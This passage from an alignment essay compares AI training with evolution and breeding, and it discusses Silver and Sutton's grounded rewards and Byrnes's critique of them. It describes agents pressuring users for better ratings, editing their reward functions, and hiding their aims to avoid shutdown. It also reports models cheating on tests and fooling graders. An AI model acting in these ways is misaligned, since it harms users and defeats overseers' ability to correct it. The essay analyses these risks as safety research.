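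Developers can do more than adjust a score. The philosopher Will MacAskill points out that they can test a model in many situations, including ones chosen to provoke bad behaviour, and can partly inspect its workings. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, prefers to compare training with selective breeding. He imagines breeding humans for friendliness, with the smartest of the friendly ones continuing to run the programme carefully, and thinks this would plausibly work until the people it produced were far more capable than anyone is now. Breeding can change motives. In an experiment that Dmitry Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959, researchers bred the foxes that were least hostile to people, and within about ten generations some pups whined for human attention and licked the experimenters.

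However, tame foxes never gain power over their breeders, whereas an AI model might gain power over people. Developers can't safely give a model real power to see how it would behave, and a capable model may not believe that a simulated test is real. This limits what testing can establish about very capable systems, although it doesn't mean the tests are useless for current ones.

### What human values add

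In 2022, Alex Turner and Pope argued that researchers should study how people acquire values during their lives. People start with crude rewards, yet many come to care about their friends, honesty or strangers they will never meet. Human lives are the best available evidence of how learning from reward shapes a capable mind, and they count against the assumption that such a mind must end up wanting the reward signal itself. Pope thinks lifetime learning is much more informative about AI than evolution is, though he doesn't consider it especially informative.

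Engineers could copy the mechanism behind human kindness if they understood it, even if no AI faces the selection pressures that produced it. Aeroplanes fly, although nobody bred them for flight. Steven Byrnes thinks human kindness depends on inherited social rewards that make it feel good to be liked or to follow a norm, and that nobody yet knows how to write these rewards down. He points out that sociopaths can understand other people's feelings without caring about them. If he is right, human lives show that some reward functions can produce good values, but not that an arbitrary one will.

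Other critics think that human behaviour hasn't moved far from what natural selection favours. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* describes the sweetener sucralose as a patch that people invented because too much sugar was making them obese, which harms health and fertility. Sucralose therefore brings people closer to evolutionary fitness, and nobody starves or stays childless because they eat it. Most people still want to live, most want children, and the population has grown from a few million before farming to over eight billion.

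Evolution partly succeeded in making people pursue reproductive fitness, but their behavior has diverged further from it as they have gained options. Birth rates have fallen sharply since reliable contraception arrived. People also pursue reproductive fitness mostly when it coincides with something they enjoy. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible could try to donate to sperm banks at little expense, but very few men donate for that reason. People who like sweetness choose sucralose over sugar because they also want to stay slim and healthy. An AI trained on a single score might have no second desire to limit the first.

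### Rewards measured in the world

If the designer comparison is the better one, what developers choose to reward matters a great deal. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. Developers of language models often train them on ratings from people who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton argue that a model trained this way can't discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from the agent's environment. An expert could rate a cake recipe by reading it, but a grounded reward would come from somebody who had eaten the cake. The signals they suggest include profit, exam results, carbon dioxide levels, hunger and pain.

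No single signal would suit every user, so Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network should compute the reward. If a user asked to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into one number. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and these reports would be used to adjust how the network combines the signals. This has the same nested loops as Singh and colleagues' search for the best reward function, with user satisfaction in place of evolutionary fitness and heart rate in place of hunger.

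To illustrate the adjustment with invented numbers, suppose the agent earns 1 point for each extra thousand steps a day and 2 points for each beat per minute that the user's resting heart rate drops. A running plan adds 2,000 steps and lowers the heart rate by three beats, so it earns 8. Pottering about the house adds 10,000 steps but doesn't lower the heart rate, so it earns 10, and the agent recommends it. When the user complains about not getting fitter, the network cuts the value of a thousand steps to 0.2 points. Pottering now earns 2 and running earns 6.4, so the agent recommends running.

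But a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, might lower the user's pulse by ten beats a minute and earn 20 without making the user any fitter. The user could take much longer to notice this mistake, because a slow pulse is usually a sign of fitness.

Silver and Sutton expect users' feedback to correct many such mistakes by trial and error. In the standard thought experiment about a machine that turns the whole Earth into paperclips, they argue, signs of human concern would change the reward before the machine got that far. They accept that this does not guarantee perfect alignment.

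In a reply soon afterwards, Byrnes agreed that agents of this kind are coming, but argued that nobody, himself included, knows how to write a reward function that would give a very capable one the motives its developers intend. Adjusting the weights on heart rate and steps doesn't help if every set of weights gives a powerful agent a reason to do something terrible, such as threatening the user to make them exercise. Making the user's satisfaction the real reward doesn't help either, because the agent could pressure or alter the user to get better reports. Rewarding only the next hour's results might remove the reason for such schemes, but also the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton hope for.

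Byrnes adds that an agent's learned aims can conflict with its reward function and lead it to change that function. Some alcoholics, for example, change their own rewards to suit their other aims by taking disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. Most people would approve of that, but a developer would be much less pleased if an agent edited its reward function to protect an aim it had picked up by accident.

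Both sides expect developers to be able to correct weak agents by noticing that something has gone wrong, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes thinks this will fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, perhaps by hiding its aims until nobody can switch it off. The agent that avoided the user in the grid of rocks and diamonds did something similar on a tiny scale. The disagreement therefore depends on whether developers will find the serious mistakes while they can still correct them.

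Silver and Sutton don't show that they will, but Byrnes supports his claim that every set of weights is dangerous with examples, not a proof. Skalse and colleagues' theorem partly supports him, because almost no simple proxy stays reliable under unlimited optimization. Laidlaw and colleagues' results favour Silver and Sutton as long as the agent stays close to familiar behaviour. But Silver and Sutton want agents to find strategies no human would think of, and those results guarantee less as strategies become more unfamiliar.

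In 2025, Byrnes attributed o3's lying and cheating to a minor fault in its training, which he expected companies to correct very soon. But GPT-5.6 Sol still cheated heavily when METR tested it in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely cheated in the *SWE-Marathon* audit, so the problem may be easier to reduce in some settings than in others. Still, ordinary correction has worked more slowly than Byrnes expected, even on systems he considered the easy case.

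He considered them the easy case because language models learn to predict human writing before developers reward them for anything. They get much of their behaviour from that writing, including ordinary politeness, so he thinks their apparent niceness is partly real. Neither comparison with evolution includes a stage like this. Byrnes's argument applies mainly to agents that would learn nearly everything from reward, but it applies more to language models as developers use more reinforcement learning to train them.

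### Do evolution's reasons apply to developers?

Survival is a poor learning signal for an animal because the animal dies only once and learns nothing from it. An AI agent can fail a million times and keep what it has learned, and thousands of copies can pool their experience. Developers can therefore often reward the final result alone. For example, Silver and Sutton describe how AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs, mostly written by people, and generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs.

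This works much less well when results are slow to arrive. If a thousand copies of an agent each ran a business for a year, developers would get a thousand results, but only after a year. Silver and Sutton point out that a drug trial can't finish overnight however clever the designer is. Developers will need intermediate signals for such tasks. Some failures are also too serious to allow even once.

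Developers are much less limited than evolution was in what they can reward. A genome can't refer to concepts that a brain hasn't yet learned, but a developer can describe the goal in plain English and have a language model grade the agent against the description. The reward can then depend on honesty or kindness instead of sweetness and skin temperature. However, the grader's measure of honesty is another learned approximation, like the preference models in Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot experiment, and the agent may find dishonest answers that the grader scores highly.

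Evolution used proxies such as hunger partly because animals don't know what helps them reproduce, and this reason for using proxies is also becoming weaker in AI training. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagines a human engineer who has just invented a mind that can plan. The engineer would turn the old rewards into statements of fact, such as that fatty food usually helps reproduction, and keep reproduction as the only goal. If fatty food stopped helping, this mind would stop eating it. Natural selection could not redesign the brain this way, but AI developers can start with a new design. Large language models can already explain what food does and usually respond to what a user means, so they need less of the guidance that hunger gives an animal.

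AI agents may still need some built-in drives. Sorg and colleagues' agents found more food with a bonus for novelty when they couldn't plan far enough ahead, and any agent in a sufficiently unfamiliar situation has that problem. Also, a model that can predict what its developers want won't necessarily act on it, because if it can predict what its grader will reward as well, it can use those predictions to satisfy either.

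One reason evolution gave animals drives such as hunger instead of a drive for survival is that no organ can sense an animal's chance of survival. Developers have the same problem, because no instrument can measure whether an AI has done what they really wanted. In some ways the problem is worse for developers. Selection acts on the descendants that animals actually leave, so an animal can't gain anything by faking them. If a drive stops producing descendants, the genes behind it become rarer, however satisfied the animal feels. But the outer loop in Silver and Sutton's proposal depends on users' reports, which a capable agent can influence.
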